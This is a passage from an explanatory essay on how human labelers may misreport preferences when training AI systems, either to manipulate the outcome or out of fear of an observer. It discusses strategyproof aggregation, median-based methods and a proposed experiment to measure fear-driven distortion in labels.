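| Response A, fairly brief and warm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Response B, very brief | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

By pretending to dislike warmth, the first labeler gets B instead of A. She gains 0.25 and the second labeler loses 0.5.

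The damage can be far greater. Suppose 100 labelers each value response A at slightly under 0.01, and one labeler values only B, also at 0.01. B rhymes, which nobody cares about, but the lone labeler pretends to love rhymes and reports the highest value the method allows, 1. B wins, and the labelers' total payoff falls from almost 1 to 0.01. The lie works because the other labelers' honest preferences are weak compared with what one person can claim.

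A strategyproof method would prevent such lies, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method with k labelers achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total value. Suppose ten labelers have ten different favorites, each worth 1 to one person and almost nothing to the rest, and they share a second choice worth almost 1 to everybody, for a total of almost 10. By the voting theorem, a strategyproof method has to let one labeler decide or choose between only two responses, possibly chosen by lottery. It will usually miss the shared second choice and get a total of about 1.

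### Taking the median

To avoid this worst case, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and use medians instead of totals. Their method estimates, with a margin of error, how much weight each labeler puts on each feature of a response, such as brevity. It then takes the median weight for each feature and chooses the policy that does best under the most pessimistic medians within those margins.

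Using the median of people's requests removes the incentive to exaggerate. If three workers want their office at 18, 20 and 23 degrees, the median is 20, and it stays at 20 if the third worker asks for 30. She could change it only by asking for less than 20, which would make the office colder.

The method isn't perfectly strategyproof, because estimation errors leave a small incentive to lie. This incentive shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The comparisons must also cover every kind of policy a lie could produce, not just good ones.

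The assumptions are strong. The designer must know the relevant features, each labeler's reward must be a weighted sum of them, and the AI must be able to set each feature independently. The brevity example violates this last assumption, since the AI can be briefer there only by being less warm. In real responses, more caution may mean less detail, so a labeler who wants detail might pretend to hate caution.

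The median also ignores how strongly people feel. If two labelers put a weight of −0.1 on a feature and a third puts +1 on it, the median is −0.1 although the average is +0.27. The guarantee of good total welfare therefore assumes that labelers' weights come from a distribution in which the median of a large group is close to its average.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, leave out estimation and ask which ways of combining known preferences are strategyproof. They also assume that preferences are weighted sums of features, but not that the AI can set each feature independently. One strategyproof rule is to answer each question as a randomly chosen person would. A person's report matters only if she is chosen, so she gains nothing by misreporting.

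This rule can do badly when a few people care strongly about something and most others mildly prefer the opposite. But that pattern was rare in real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses, so the loss was limited. The worst-case bounds are therefore a poor guide to how much would typically be lost by ensuring honest feedback.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also find that ordinary RLHF, which pools all the labels, is close to strategyproof if labelers always choose the response they prefer. But real labelers are less consistent, and someone who mildly prefers one response might honestly pick it 60 percent of the time. She gains influence if she picks it every time instead.

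### An employer who can read the robot's estimate

All these players want to influence what the AI does. Someone who is afraid may care more about what other people learn from the AI. In an assistance game, the robot tries to satisfy the human's preferences, but whoever controls the robot could read its estimate of them.

The human who values a paperclip at 0.9 gets a total of 82.8 if she makes two paperclips and the robot makes 90. She gets 51 if she makes one paperclip and one staple and the robot makes 50 of each. Suppose her employer prefers staples and will punish anyone the robot identifies as preferring paperclips. If the penalty is greater than the difference of 31.8, she makes one of each. She does this to hide her preference from the robot, whereas the human who valued a paperclip at 0.49 did it to teach the robot. A robot that expects teaching will conclude that she values paperclips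 and staples almost equally.

Keeping the estimate secret wouldn't solve her problem. The employer could still see the robot making 90 paperclips, so the robot could protect her only by helping her less.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution fails here because people can no longer signal one of the goals without a penalty. Making people live with the results of their demonstrations doesn't ensure honesty either. It discourages lying about lunch, since the liar has to eat the wrong one, but someone who likes paperclips may still lie to avoid being penalized for it.

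Strategyproof methods remove the incentive to lie in order to influence the AI, but not the incentive to lie out of fear. Suppose 1,000 labelers share a model that answers each question as a random labeler would, and one of them would gain 10 units if the model were willing to criticize her employer. Her honest report changes the answer one time in 1,000, so it is worth 0.01 units to her. If her manager can see her labels, even a slight fear outweighs that. A few liars can't move the median far, but if three of five labelers hide the same opinion, the median won't reflect it.

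Frightened labelers also need less information than manipulative ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule", but probably few people who label chatbot responses understand it. A labeler who wants to hide an opinion only has to know what her manager would dislike.

Some methods use the platform's power to encourage honesty. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) adjusts each worker's weight so that truthful feedback earns more influence or pay in the long run. But workers who depend on that pay may try to guess which answers the platform wants. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the platform's contracting process can determine who does the labeling. Workers whose honest answers the platform dislikes might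 therefore never appear in the data.

### Adding fear to the model

The model that Milli and Dragan tested already includes a term for teaching, and a term for fear could have the same form. A person would then choose the action x with the highest value of

u(x) + κ · (rise in the robot's belief in her true preference) − F · (rise in the observer's belief that she has a forbidden preference)

Here u(x) is what the action is worth to her, κ is how much she cares about teaching, and F is how much she would lose if the observer became certain. The published model has only the first two terms.

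Suppose κ is zero for the reader of the two newspapers, and the observer takes her choices at face value. He initially thinks she is equally likely to prefer either paper by 1 unit. The probability he gives to her preferring the dissident paper rises to 73 percent if he sees her with it and falls to 27 percent if he sees her with the neutral one. If F is about 4.3, this difference of 46 percentage points makes reading the dissident paper 2 units worse for her, as in the original example.

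An observer who expects fear knows that even readers who prefer the dissident paper usually avoid it, so seeing her with the neutral one reassures him less. His two estimates become 85 and 43 percent, and the penalty for choosing the dissident paper falls to about 1.8. The learner therefore has to know both how much she fears the observer and how sophisticated she thinks he is.

If the cost is 2 and the learner knows it, the correction is simple. It adds 2 to the gap it infers from her choices. But if the learner assumes fear in everyone, it makes new mistakes:

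| Reader | Gap in watched choices | Naive learner infers | Learner that assumes fear infers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefers dissident paper by 1, afraid | −1 | −1 (wrong paper) | +1 |
| Prefers dissident paper by 1, not afraid | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| Prefers neutral paper by 1, afraid | −3 | −3 | −1 |
| Prefers neutral paper by 1, not afraid | −1 | −1 | +1 (wrong paper) |

The first and last readers behave identically, so neither learner can get both right. Milli and Dragan argue for the literal robot, but they assume that people who depart from literal behavior make the robot's job easier. Frightened people make it harder, so the argument doesn't settle which mistake is safer. Which learner makes the better assumption depends on how common fear is and on whether it is worse to recommend a dissident paper to someone who dislikes it or to withhold it from someone who wants it.

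### Data that could measure the fear

To separate the first reader from the last, the learner needs data in which fear changes and preferences don't.

A company that trains a chatbot on its employees' feedback could get such data by randomly telling some employees that their labels will train the chatbot and others that they won't. Within each group, managers could see the labels of a randomly chosen half of the employees, and only an outside research institute could see the rest. Comparing the two groups would show how much employees change their labels to teach the chatbot, and comparing the halves within each group would show how much they change them out of fear of their managers. Treiman's bargaining experiments varied only whether participants were told they were training an AI, and involved no manager who could punish them.

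Suppose employees choosing between a response that criticizes the company and one that praises it pick the critical one 30 percent of the time when managers can see their labels and 50 percent of the time when managers can't. In the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the critical response's reward is about 0.85 units lower than the other's when managers can see the labels, and the two rewards are equal when they can't. Visibility to managers therefore lowers the relative reward of choosing the critical response by about 0.85 units on average. The company should also include harmless comparisons, such as two recipes, much as the Russian surveys included Castro.

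The estimate would be too low if employees didn't trust the institute. Like the correction for Wikipedia views, it would also fix only the average and not each person's answers, because employees who dislike the company have the most to hide and those with other job offers have less to lose by answering truthfully.
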